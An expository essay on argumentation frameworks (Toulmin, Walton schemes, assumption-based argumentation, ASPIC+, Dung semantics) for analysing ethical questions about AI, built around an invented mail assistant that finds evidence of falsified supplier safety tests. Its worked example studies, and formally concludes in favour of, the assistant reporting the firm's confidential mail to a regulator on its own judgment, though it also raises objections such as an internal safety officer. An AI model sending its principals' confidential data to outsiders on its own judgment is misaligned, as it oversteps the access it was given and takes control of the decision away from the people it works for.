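# Argumentation as a framework for analysing ethical questions about AI systems

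## Why treat a moral question as an exchange of arguments

Argumentation theory is the study of how people support, challenge and defend claims when new information may overturn the reasons on either side. Philosophers, linguists, legal scholars and computer scientists contribute to it, and some apply its methods to ethical questions about artificial intelligence, such as what an AI system ought to do in a hard case and whether anyone ought to use it at all.

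The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Argumentation is the activity of producing and exchanging arguments, typically because somebody doubts or rejects a claim. Most moral arguments are practical, meaning that their conclusions recommend a course of action. But they also rely on factual claims, so a disagreement about what to do can be partly a disagreement about what happened.

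### The mail assistant

Take an invented case. An AI assistant handles a firm's mail, and among the messages it finds signs that a supplier falsified safety tests. One message has a laboratory report attached. Should the assistant tell the regulator? Five arguments bear on the matter:

- (a) The assistant should report the matter to the regulator, because people are in danger.
- (b) The assistant should report nothing outside the firm, because the firm entrusted it with the mail in confidence.
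- (c) Confidence does not cover evidence of serious danger.
- (d) The messages alone do not establish falsification, and there is no other evidence.
- (e) The attached laboratory report is other evidence.

Arguments (a) and (b) support incompatible actions. Argument (c) doesn't support any action by itself, but is an objection to (b), on the grounds that the duty of confidence doesn't extend as far as (b) requires. Argument (d) is a doubt about the facts behind (a), and (e) rebuts only half of (d), since the messages alone might prove little even if the report counts as evidence. We therefore can't just ask which of the five sounds best, because the strength of (a) depends on the strength of (d), which depends in turn on (e).

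### Rules that hold until an exception turns up

Argument (b) rests on the familiar rule that confidences should be kept. A clerk who opens a letter marked "private" may rightly conclude that its contents should go no further. If the clerk then reads on and finds a plan to poison someone, that conclusion no longer stands, even though the letter is still private and the rule is still a good one. This kind of reasoning is called defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes as rationally compelling but not deductively valid.

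If the premises of a deductively valid argument are true, its conclusion must also be true, so adding a premise cannot make the argument invalid. If C follows from A and B, then C also follows from A, B and D, whatever D is. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and the clerk's reasoning lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes defeasible reasoners as reserving the right to withdraw a conclusion when they learn more.

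Moral and legal philosophers knew about this phenomenon long before computer scientists studied it. In 1930 David Ross described prima facie obligations, such as the obligation to keep a promise. Such an obligation gives someone a good reason to think they ought to act on it, but other considerations can override that reason. H. L. A. Hart pointed out to the Aristotelian Society in 1949 that a claim to have a contract may fail even when the facts meet the standard definition, because a judge must allow for exceptional circumstances. The phenomenon is not limited to norms. *Defeasible Reasoning*, by the epistemologist Pollock, begins with perception. Someone who believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey has a justified belief, even though the wall might be another colour.

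Pollock also distinguished two ways new information can undermine an inference. Rebutting information is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Undercutting information is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, and it may leave open whether the conclusion is true. The danger to people in argument (a) rebuts (b) because it is a reason to do the opposite of what (b) recommends. Argument (c)'s limit on confidence undercuts (b) because it removes the support for silence without adding any for disclosure.

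Pollock went too far in thinking that the older view, on which good reasoning has to be deductively valid, was thoroughly discredited. Some philosophers still treat validity as the first test of an argument, and they can make (b) valid by adding the premise that no exception applies. This is legitimate but gains little, because the question was whether an exception applies, and the firm can answer that only provisionally. Writing every exception into the rule beforehand is no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a full list is out of reach for laws of nature, because some exceptions are ones that nobody has yet met or can perhaps imagine. Moral rules seem to be in the same position, or a worse one. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that ethics rests on general principles, observes that giving pleasure usually counts in favour of an action but counts against it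 when the people pleased are enjoying someone else's suffering.

### Contradictory rules in classical logic

Suppose the assistant's designers ignore all this and give it two rules without exceptions. Whenever people are in danger, it is permissible to inform the regulator. It is never permissible to pass confidential mail to an outsider. In the supplier case both rules apply, since informing the regulator means passing on the mail. Let R stand for "it is permissible to send these messages to the regulator". The assistant's premises now entail both R and its negation, ¬R. In classical logic, the standard system of the textbooks, any statement Q whatsoever then follows:

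1. R (from the first rule)
2. ¬R (from the second rule)
3. R or Q (from 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true part)
4. Q (from 2 and 3, since one of the two holds and it is not R)

Q might be "it is permissible to delete the laboratory report". The derivation is usually named after the logician C. I. Lewis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons with finding it in the twelfth century. Logicians call the result explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives a moral example from Alan Weir, in which a political leader believes that war is always wrong but must enter one because people will otherwise die. If explosion were good reasoning, the leader could infer that bombing civilians is fine, but nobody facing a dilemma reasons that way, or should.

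This is a practical problem for a computer, because stored information is often inconsistent and there is no general procedure for finding every contradiction. The inconsistencies arise because people make mistakes when they enter information or because it comes from several sources, which is especially true of a firm's mail.

Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski developed the first of them in 1948. He imagined a discussion in which one person asserts a claim and another denies it, and he blocked the step that would join the two assertions into a single contradictory statement. An argumentation framework likewise keeps conflicting arguments separate. It records which arguments count against which others, and is then used to find arguments that a person could accept together.

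### Computing the verdict of one moral theory

The designers might also avoid contradiction by choosing a single moral theory and having the assistant calculate what that theory requires. A utilitarian assistant would estimate the good and harm in each course of action and choose the best. This is attractive because a consistent theory won't produce contradictory instructions and, with enough information, will produce an answer.

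The difficulty is choosing whose moral theory to use. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) consider machines whose conduct matters to several stakeholders, including users, makers and legal authorities. These parties may not share a moral theory, and some may have none. A company can firmly believe that its mail is confidential without any view about utility or duty in general. Liao and colleagues need the parties' reasons, because a "yes" or "no" from each is not enough and they do not want a majority vote to decide whether an action is moral.

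Applying a theory also requires facts. A utilitarian can allow for doubt about the safety tests by assigning a probability to falsification, but must still determine what that probability is. The dispute between (d) and (e) over whether there is evidence beyond the messages is about that probability.

People can treat a moral question as an exchange of arguments without giving up their ethical theories, which become sources of arguments. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) describes two friends, Emmanuel and Jeremy, who meet a beggar asking for money. Emmanuel feels a duty to give people in need what they ask for. Jeremy replies that money may harm the man and that food would be better. Emmanuel answers that food won't help if the man needs medicine or clothing, and Jeremy says that at least it can't hurt him. Emmanuel argues roughly as a Kantian and Jeremy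 roughly as a utilitarian, yet each can understand and respond to the other's point.

One drawback is that the exchange may not yield a single answer. Liao and colleagues concede that two or more options can come out equally justified. Another is that an argument can survive every objection raised so far and still be wrong.

### The informal and the formal tradition

The methods come from two bodies of work. Both arose from dissatisfaction with mathematical logic, which Frege, Russell and others developed for proofs and which fits everyday argument badly.

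The informal tradition owes most to Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin denied that formal deductive logic could capture every significant argument. He distinguished an argument's warrant, the general rule that permits the step from the facts to the conclusion, from its rebuttals, the circumstances in which that rule does not apply. "Keep confidences" is a warrant for (b), and serious danger is a possible rebuttal. Douglas Walton later catalogued common patterns of argument as argument schemes, which are templates with critical questions for testing each use. Work in this tradition analyses arguments internally, by identifying the premises and assessing whether they are acceptable and how well they support the conclusion.

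The formal tradition grew out of attempts in artificial intelligence to program defeasible reasoning. Its central text is *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, by the computer scientist Dung (1995), who praised Toulmin's account of how arguments are built but set their structure aside. Dung's theory treats an argument as an abstract item and considers only which other arguments it attacks and which attack it. Dung introduces the idea with two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise the first's government. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. Neither can now claim victory, because the same reasoning applies to both governments. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify only the refusal by the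 first speaker's government, and wins if the exchange ends there.

Dung sums up the principle with the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best". The underlying idea, which Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, attributes to logics of argumentation generally, is that an argument warrants its conclusion only if someone can defend it against counterarguments. The proverb sounds cynical, especially as nobody in the example has checked whether the charge of terrorism is true, but the speaker wins only if the exchange stops there. A good reply would change the result.

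An analyst needs both traditions. Dung's method can determine which of (a) to (e) stand once someone has written them down and said which opposes which, but it cannot show that (d) is a poor reading of the messages. An analyst using Toulmin's or Walton's tools might notice that, but would still have to work out what follows for the other four.

### Machines that weigh reasons

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* questions whether this is one subject, because weak versions are hard to distinguish from ordinary product safety and strong ones presuppose machines that are full moral agents. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes two kinds of agent that fall between these extremes. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their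 design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is too close. Explicit ethical agents identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what they should do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor did not think this required consciousness or free will.

A mail assistant that is technically unable to write to anyone outside the firm would keep confidences implicitly. An assistant that can write to the regulator, and has to decide whether (c) releases it from (b), would need to be an explicit agent.

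Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, accept the distinction but object to how Moor draws it. His test depends on the machine's internal reasoning, and modern systems are too complex and opaque for a regulator to determine what that is. They propose two conditions for explicit agency that an outside observer can apply. Some theory of which actions are ethical must predict the machine's behaviour better than any rival theory, and nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose those actions. A floor-cleaning robot that provably never pushes a toddler downstairs is therefore an implicit agent, even if it is clever in other ways.

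A machine without the guarantee may still be worth wanting because, as Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue, the most important norms are vague and sensitive to context, so applying them takes judgement. The assistant that cannot write to outsiders will never betray a confidence, even when doing so would save lives. For explicit agents, they suggest a different assurance, that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. The firm could not promise what the assistant will decide about the supplier, but it might promise that the assistant will consider arguments (c) and (d) before deciding.

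### Four uses

People put these methods to at least four uses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Human analysts can use arguments to think through what a system should do. Jeromela, for example, sets out the considerations in a dilemma about autonomous vehicles as a graph of arguments and attacks. The graph helps the people who must decide how the vehicle should behave, and the vehicle itself does no moral reasoning. A firm's managers might likewise write out (a) to (e) before they switch the mail assistant on.

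A machine can also do the weighing while it runs. Liao and colleagues designed their Jiminy, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio, as a component of a larger system. In one example, a smart speaker may have overheard evidence of a crime and could alert the household, the authorities or nobody. The Jiminy builds arguments from the parties' norms and returns a recommendation with a justification. In this setting, a flaw in the method leads directly to a wrong action, with perhaps no person able to catch it.

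Developers have to justify putting a whole system into service. They might argue, for example, that it is acceptable for this assistant to read this firm's mail. Good decisions by the assistant would support that conclusion but not establish it. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but the person could still reasonably insist on choosing it.

Finally, evaluators can use arguments to judge whether a model's moral reasons are good. Moor saw two ways to gather evidence, which were to compare the machine's decisions with people's or to ask the machine to justify them. Moor thought asking for justifications was more credible because people so often disagree about ethics. Justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would be inductive evidence that the machine was competent in that area. But persuasiveness is a risky measure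 for a system that writes well. An assistant might fluently give (c) when asked why it wrote to the regulator, even though it wrote for some other reason, or it might drop the argument as soon as someone raises (d).

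## Building an ethical argument

Put briefly, argument (a) is that the assistant should tell the regulator because people are in danger. This version has a premise and a conclusion, but it leaves out how anyone knows about the danger and what telling the regulator would achieve, so a critic has little to assess. Argument schemes and formal rules are two ways to make the arguer supply these details.

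### Schemes and critical questions

Walton's argument schemes have slots for the premises and the conclusion, and anyone who uses a scheme must be able to answer its critical questions. Aristotle sorted arguments similarly in the *Topics*. The catalogue Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 has dozens of schemes, most of them defeasible.

Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, uses Walton's argument from position to know as an example. A witness is in a position to know whether a statement is true, and asserts it, so the statement is true. Walton's critical questions are whether the witness was in a position to know, whether the witness made the assertion, and whether the witness is honest. If the witness was somewhere else or never made the assertion, one of the premises is false. A dishonest witness may satisfy both premises, but dishonesty undermines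 the inference from the assertion to its truth, so it is an undercutter in Pollock's sense. Prakken therefore treats the scheme as a defeasible rule of inference and its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments.

Five of Walton's schemes are common in ethics:

- Argument from consequences: doing A will probably have good (or bad) effects, so one should (or should not) do A. How likely are the effects, and are there others that point the opposite way?
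- Argument from established rule: a rule requires people in this position to do A, so this person should do A. Does the rule cover this act, does another rule override it, and is the case an exception?
- Argument from an exceptional case: the rule would normally apply, but this case is an exception, so the rule does not bind here. Do people already recognise exceptions of this kind? If not, what shows that the rule should give way?
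- Argument from analogy: this case resembles another in which A was right, so A is right here. Do the cases differ in a way that matters, and is there an equally similar case in which A was wrong?
- Argument from expert opinion: an expert in some field says that a statement in that field is true, so it is true. Is the person a credible expert, in the right field, and trustworthy? What exactly did the expert say, do other experts agree, and what is the evidence?

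Argument (b) is an argument from established rule, and (c) is an argument from an exceptional case. An analogy supports (c), since the clerk who finds a poisoning plot in a private letter may break a confidence to save a life, and so the assistant may too. A critic would soon point out that the clerk has read a plan, while the assistant has read hints about tests already done.

Expert opinion is probably the hardest of these to use in ethics. An engineer's word that the supplier's parts will crack is good support for a premise of (a), but a philosopher's word that the assistant ought to report them is much weaker support, because it is unclear whether anyone is an expert on that question in the way the engineer is an expert on metal.

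### A scheme for practical reasoning

An argument from established rule takes the rule as given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, start from the particular situation instead. They follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that sensible people work through a serious moral question in detail and only then condense the answer into a principle for similar cases. Their scheme extends one of Walton's, in which an agent has a goal and should do what is sufficient to achieve it. It has five parts:

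- In circumstances R,
- the agent should do action A,
- to bring about new circumstances S,
- which will realise goal G
- and so promote value V.

The negative version justifies an action by what it prevents. In circumstances R, the agent should do A to avoid circumstances S, which would realise goal G and so demote value V. "Goal" is an awkward word here, since G is the feature of S that the agent wants to avoid. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat completed arguments from both versions the same way.

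Walton's scheme has only a goal where this one has S, G and V. *States, goals and values*, a later paper that revises the scheme, explains the difference using the example of a customer who walks into a bar on a hot day. Asked what they want, the customer might say a pint of lager, to quench their thirst, or to be happier. All three answers are true, but each is open to different objections. If the bar has no lager, water will quench the customer's thirst, and if the customer isn't thirsty, there may be other ways to be happier.

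The parts also vary independently. Quenching a thirst promotes happiness in a bar and survival in a desert. One goal can also promote one value while demoting another, as when withdrawing the supplier's parts protects the people who use them but puts the supplier's staff out of work. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore attach the plus or minus sign to the value and leave the goal neutral. The sign also applies to a change rather than to the resulting state. Having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before, and similarly, a report to the regulator promotes safety only if the regulator doesn't already know.

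Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions for the scheme, which fall into six groups by what they challenge:

| Challenge to | Questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as the arguer believes? Could they be? Is the action possible? |
| The consequences | Will the action have these consequences? Are they possible? Will they realise the goal? Is the goal attainable? Does it promote the value? |
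| The lack of alternatives | Could something else produce the same consequences, the same goal or the same value (three questions)? Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? |
| The side effects | Does the action also demote the value in question? Does it demote a different one? Does it promote a different one? |
| The value's legitimacy | Is this a value that anyone ought to promote? |
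| Other agents' choices | Will the others do their part? |

One of these questions asks whether the action promotes some further value. It makes most sense as a doubt about the stated reason, since promoting another value ought to count in the action's favour. If reporting the supplier would also win the assistant's maker good publicity, a critic may wonder whether safety had much to do with the decision.

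### Argument (a) in the scheme

The manager's sentence becomes much longer. The firm's mail contains messages suggesting that a supplier falsified safety tests on parts that people are using (R). The assistant should send the messages to the regulator (A), so that the regulator investigates and orders the parts out of use (S). Nobody will then rely on parts with falsified tests (G), which promotes the value of life (V).

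Argument (d) is a negative answer to the question of whether the circumstances are true, and (e) is part of the reply. The question about other agents matters because the assistant cannot withdraw the parts itself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon at first treated this question as a doubt about consequences. They later separated it because the arguer can reply differently, by explaining why the other party has an interest in cooperating. A regulator with a legal duty to investigate probably has such an interest.

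Asking about side effects leads to (b), since sending the messages demotes confidentiality. It also leads to an objection that was not among the original five. If staff learn that the assistant reports what it reads, they may stop writing about safety problems, and reporting would then demote the value it was meant to promote. Asking about alternatives leads to another new objection. The assistant could tell the firm's own safety officer, who might get the parts withdrawn just as quickly without a breach of confidence. This is arguably the best objection to (a) so far, though it depends on the safety officer being honest and prompt.

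Whether the value V is legitimate hardly matters here, because nobody disputes that life is worth protecting, but it would matter if V were a rival supplier's profits.

### Construction from assumptions

A program that builds arguments needs the steps between the messages and the conclusion, and the scheme doesn't provide them. In assumption-based argumentation, as Toni (2014) describes it in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, a modeller supplies four things:

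- a language, which is a set of sentences;
- rules of the form "head ← body", which allow the program to conclude the head once it has everything in the body;
- assumptions, which are sentences that an argument may take for granted;
- a contrary for each assumption, which is the sentence that a critic has to establish in order to attack it.

An argument is then a deduction of a sentence from assumptions using the rules. The rules cannot be attacked, so an argument can be attacked only through its assumptions.

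Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, show how to write a moral dilemma in this form. A care robot brings medication to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. The assumptions are the ethical principles that the robot should act beneficently and that it should respect autonomy. High risk and beneficence together yield giving the medication, and refusal and autonomy together yield withholding it. Giving medication to a patient who refuses it yields the contrary of respecting autonomy, and withholding it when the risk is high yields the contrary of acting beneficently. If the modeller deletes the fact that the patient refuses, the conflict disappears and both principles support giving the medication.

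Argument (a) fits the same pattern. Four rules are enough:

1. messages ←
2. falsified ← messages, credible
3. exposed ← falsified, in use
4. report ← exposed, effective, protect life

Rule 1 has an empty body, so it states as a fact that the mail contains the messages. "Exposed" means people are using parts whose tests the supplier falsified. The four assumptions are that the messages are credible, that the parts are in use, that a report to the regulator would be effective, and that the principle of protecting life applies. Their contraries might be "inconclusive", "withdrawn", "ignored" and "exempt".

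The program can work backwards from the conclusion, replacing each sentence with the body of a rule that yields it:

- {report}
- {exposed, effective, protect life}, by rule 4
- {falsified, in use, effective, protect life}, by rule 3
- {messages, credible, in use, effective, protect life}, by rule 2
- {credible, in use, effective, protect life}, by rule 1

Only assumptions remain, so the construction is complete. The usual notation is {credible, in use, effective, protect life} ⊢ report.

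To attack this argument, (d) must derive "inconclusive". The modeller could add the rule "inconclusive ← no other evidence" and make "no other evidence" an assumption, with "other evidence" as its contrary. Argument (e) then needs two more rules, "laboratory report ←" and "other evidence ← laboratory report". But (e) now rests on no assumptions, so nothing can attack it, even though the report is an email attachment and could be forged. To allow for forgery, the rule for "other evidence" needs an extra assumption that the report is genuine.

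### Construction from strict and defeasible rules

ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007, represents some of an argument's uncertainty in its rules. Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* distinguishes strict rules (→), whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules (⇒), whose premises only create a presumption in its favour. It similarly divides the starting information into axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to attack. Each item of starting information is an argument, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a new one.

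Take "messages" as an axiom and "in use" and "effective" as ordinary premises. Argument (a) is then A6:

- A1: messages
- A2: A1 ⇒ falsified
- A3: in use
- A4: A2, A3 → exposed
- A5: effective
- A6: A4, A5 ⇒ report

A critic can attack either of the two ordinary premises, or either of the two defeasible steps and its conclusion. These are the same four weak points as before. The assumption "credible" is now the defeasible arrow in A2, and "protect life" is now the one in A6. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) makes the same translation in the other direction. It writes the default "Quakers are usually pacifists" as an ordinary rule with an added assumption, whose contrary is that the person is not a pacifist.

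In ASPIC+, the modeller can also name a defeasible rule and then build an argument that the rule does not apply. Argument (b) might use a rule named *k*, "confidential ⇒ do not report". Argument (c), with the conclusion "not *k*", would then undercut (b).

The strict step to A4 uses "exposed" rather than "danger" because "exposed" follows from the other two sentences by definition. Falsified tests make danger likely without guaranteeing it, so a step to "danger" has to be defeasible. Making that step strict could lead to a false conclusion, because Modgil and Prakken recommend that a modeller who includes a strict rule also include its transpositions. If P and Q guarantee R, then P and not-R guarantee not-Q. If an independent laboratory later tested the parts and found them sound, the parts would be in use with nobody in danger, and the transposed rule would prove that the supplier never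 falsified the tests.

The choice of framework is partly a matter of taste. Assumption-based argumentation has fewer parts and puts every weak point in a single list. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) points out that the standard form of assumption-based argumentation has no explicit preferences among arguments. ASPIC+ allows them. Modgil and Prakken also see some merit in modelling how people ordinarily jump to conclusions they may later have to withdraw. In both frameworks the modeller chooses the rules, and the mathematics does not prevent foolish choices.

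### Missing premises and missing arguments

People rarely state the moral premise of an argument, perhaps because it seems obvious. Prakken describes a dispute over whether newspapers may publish a story about a politician's illness. Both sides agree that the story concerns the politician's health, that health is a private matter and that the politician objects to publication. These points imply nothing about what newspapers may do until one side adds the principle that they may not publish private information without consent. The other side accepts this principle and replies with another, that newspapers may publish anything of public significance.

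An analyst who supplies a missing premise has to choose how strong to make it. For (a), "always prevent serious harm" easily supports the conclusion but is easy to refute. "Report serious harm when nobody else will" is more plausible, but it may not apply to a firm with a good safety officer. Both versions omit the premise that acting on the danger is the assistant's job and not the manager's. In rule 4, this premise is only implicit in the word "report". Someone could agree that the regulator must be told about the tests and still deny that software should decide whether to tell it.

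Ethical arguments can also omit factual premises. When Atkinson and Bench-Capon wrote a program to simulate a dilemma about taking another person's insulin, they had to specify whether insulin was on sale, because otherwise the program generated spurious arguments.

Another difficulty is that one consideration can fit several schemes. The need to keep the firm's mail confidential could be framed as an established rule, a prediction that people will stop trusting assistants that disclose confidential information, an analogy with a doctor's duty, or an action that promotes the value of privacy. The choice determines which questions the arguer has to face. A rule raises the question of exceptions, which is where (b) is weakest, whereas a prediction raises a question of likelihood that may be impossible to answer. An advocate can pick whichever version is easier to defend, while an analyst who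 writes down all four risks counting one reason four times. A sensible test is whether the versions could fail separately. The prediction about trust could turn out false while the rule remained a good one, so those two deserve separate entries. The appeal to privacy doesn't deserve its own entry if it only restates the rule.

The more serious problem is that the analysis leaves out any argument nobody thinks of. In an example from Toni's tutorial, someone out for a walk wants to grab a piece of lasagna that a friend is offering round. The objection is that the walker probably has no fork and has dirty hands. The reply is that there may be a fork after all, and that the others don't matter. Toni remarks that these three arguments justify taking the lasagna dialectically, "although possibly not ethically". The obvious moral objection, that the others would like some too, has no effect because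 nobody raised it.

Defenders of schemes can reply, with some justification, that critical questions exist to prompt the search for missing arguments. Asking the questions about (a) revealed the role of the safety officer and the danger of frightening staff into silence. Neither was in the original list, and a person under pressure could easily have missed both. The same questions are useful for probing a language model's moral reasoning.

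But a question such as "does the action demote some other value?" only describes a kind of objection. Somebody still has to know what the other values are, because a program can consider only the values in its model. *States, goals and values* assigns eight of the seventeen questions, including the one about legitimacy, to the stage when people formulate the problem, before the program compares any actions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave equality out of their model for simplicity, so no argument from equality can appear in it.

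In its original form, the scheme also considered only the state immediately after the action, so it would have missed the effect when staff gradually stop writing about safety problems. *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, later addressed this limit with further schemes. The list of questions is not provably complete either. It had sixteen entries until its inventors began to model actions that need more than one agent.

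Atkinson and Bench-Capon also suggest attaching each value to a particular person, so that the analyst asks whose life or whose freedom is at stake. But this works only for people already in the model. Somebody wrote the messages about the falsified tests, perhaps an employee of the supplier who would lose their job if the regulator saw them. None of the seventeen questions mentions that person, so an analyst who had not wondered who wrote the messages could answer every question without noticing the omission.

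## How arguments attack one another and which survive

Before using Dung's theory, an analyst has to decide which arguments attack which, and in ethics much of the disagreement is about that.

### Three kinds of attack

Pollock's rebutting attacks target an argument's conclusion, and undercutting attacks target the step from the premises to the conclusion. A third kind, undermining attacks, target a premise. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, use the argument that animals have a right to be left unharmed, so we should ban animal testing. It is open to all three:

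- Rebutting: animal tests lead to medicines that save many lives, so we should not ban them.
- Undermining: animals are very unlike humans, so they have no such right.
- Undercutting: some animal tests do no harm, so a right to be left unharmed is no reason to ban all testing.

Each attack needs a different reply. To answer the person who cites the medicines, a defender of the ban has to weigh them against the right, but weighing doesn't help against someone who denies that the right exists. The person who mentions harmless tests may believe in the right and even favour a ban on other grounds, so the defender has to show that the right covers everything the ban forbids.

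In the supplier case, (a) and (b) rebut each other, (c) undercuts (b), and (e) undermines (d). Argument (d) attacks (a) in both frameworks, undercutting a step in the ASPIC+ version and undermining an assumption in the assumption-based version. Although (d) concerns an early step, it counts against the whole of (a) that depends on that step, because an attack on part of an argument counts against everything built on that part.

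The direction of an attack matters more. Rebuttals normally run both ways, although a ranking of values can make one side's attack fail. Undercutting runs one way, because the rule that confidences should be kept is not evidence about when exceptions apply. Whether undermining runs both ways is disputed. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that a premise can attack back, because "animals have this right" and "animals have no such right" contradict each other. ASPIC+ allows this when the premise is an ordinary one and the attacker's last step is defeasible. But the premise of (d) that (e) attacks, "there is no other evidence", is an assumption that holds only until somebody produces some, so it is reasonable to let (e) attack (d) without (d) attacking back.

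### Attacks that nobody has written down

Analysts can miss attacks as well as arguments. Suppose an independent laboratory has retested the supplier's parts and found them safe, and the analyst records that this counts against the claim that the parts are dangerous. Another argument in the file claims that the parts are dangerous and that the supplier knows it. The retest counts against that claim too, but nobody has recorded that attack.

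Jeromela describes a framework, designed by Esther Anna Corsi and Christian Fermüller, that finds such arrows. They call it semi-abstract because it represents each argument's claim by a formula of propositional logic but leaves the premises unanalysed. Let F → G mean that an argument with claim F attacks an argument with claim G. The general principle is then:

If F → G, and G′ entails G, then F → G′.

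Anyone who rejects a conclusion must reject whatever would prove it. "The parts are dangerous and the supplier knows it" entails "the parts are dangerous", so an argument that attacks the second claim also attacks the first, which supplies the missing arrow. An argument against telling the regulator or the police is likewise an argument against telling either one. Other principles cover negation and "if" statements. For example, an argument that attacks a claim does not also attack the claim's negation. Before applying the principles, the analyst adds an argument for every part of every formula, so that the new arrows have something to point to.

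Corsi and Fermüller also use attacks to define what follows from what, without mentioning truth. A claim follows from some premises if every argument that attacks the claim also attacks at least one of the premises. Jeromela illustrates this with an example that doesn't quite work. Its premises are that fast-food burgers contain vegetables and that meals containing vegetables are usually healthy, and its conclusion is that the burgers are healthy. Because of "usually", someone can accept both premises and object that burgers are an exception, which is an undercutting attack. The definition suits deductive steps better than the defeasible ones that moral arguments mostly use.

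One can also infer too many attacks. One full set of principles makes this kind of consequence coincide with classical logic, but it includes the principle that an argument must attack the negation of any claim it does not attack. In ethics that would be absurd, since the retest attacks neither the claim that confidences matter nor its negation. Corsi and Fermüller favour a weaker set without this principle.

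Jeromela tried to apply the framework to a dilemma about an autonomous car and concluded that propositional logic was not expressive enough. It cannot represent "should" and has no quantifiers, and the variable for "people are killed" changed its meaning from one argument to the next. Giving each whole claim its own letter would avoid some of these problems, but the formulas would then share no parts, and the principles would yield no new attacks. So for most moral questions, people still have to specify the attacks by hand.

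### Dung's definitions

Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (A, R). A is a set of arguments, and R ⊆ A × A is the set of attacks, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x attacks y. For the mail assistant,

A = {a, b, c, d, e}

R = {(a, b), (b, a), (c, b), (d, a), (e, d)}.

The remaining definitions concern a set S of arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker.
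- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

The set {a, c} is conflict-free but not admissible, because (d) attacks (a) and neither member attacks (d). The set {a, e} is admissible, since (a) attacks (b) and (e) attacks (d). It isn't preferred, because adding (c) gives a larger admissible set.

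The grounded extension needs one more definition. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. (This F is a function and has nothing to do with the formula F above.) A fixed point of F is a set S for which F(S) = S, meaning that S contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point, the one that every other fixed point contains. In a finite graph we can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

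1. F(∅) = {c, e}, since nothing attacks (c) or (e).
2. F({c, e}) = {a, c, e}, since (c) attacks (b) and (e) attacks (d), and (a) has no other attackers.
3. F({a, c, e}) = {a, c, e}.

So the grounded extension is {a, c, e}, and the assistant should report. The procedure always works because a set defends everything its subsets defend, so the sets can only grow, and in a finite graph they must stop growing. Readers can find the grounded extension just as easily on paper by accepting every argument that has no attackers, crossing out whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeating with what is left.

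Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and every preferred extension contains it. Grounded and preferred extensions differ in how they treat an argument that defends itself. Argument (a) attacks its attacker (b). If (e) defeats (d), that alone is enough to put (a) in a preferred extension, but not in the grounded extension, which has to start from arguments without attackers. In the full graph this makes no difference, because (c) also defeats (b). The set {a, c, e} is therefore the grounded extension, and it is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

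A graph may have no stable extension. Suppose three employees each make a statement that gives a reason to distrust the next employee's, in a circle. Any two of the statements conflict, and accepting only one leaves another that is neither accepted nor attacked by the accepted one. The only admissible set is the empty set, so it is both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension.

### Changing the supplier case

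Adding or removing a single argument can change the verdict. We now add argument (f), that the assistant should tell the user and leave reporting to them. It conflicts with (a) over who should report, so the two attack each other.

| Arguments | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | {a, c, e} | {a, c, e} |
| Without c | {e} | {a, e} and {b, e} |
| Without e | {c, d} | {c, d} |
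| Without c and e | {b, d} | {b, d} |
| With f added to all five | {c, e} | {a, c, e} and {c, e, f} |

Without (c), nobody has questioned how far the duty of confidence extends. The evidence of danger and the duty of confidence attack each other, and Dung's theory gives no way to choose between them.

Without (e), neither reporting nor silence has support, because (d) removes the reason to report and (c) removes the reason for silence. An assistant that acts only on accepted arguments will then stay silent, even though no accepted argument supports silence. Designers have to decide what such an assistant does by default, and that decision needs its own moral justification.

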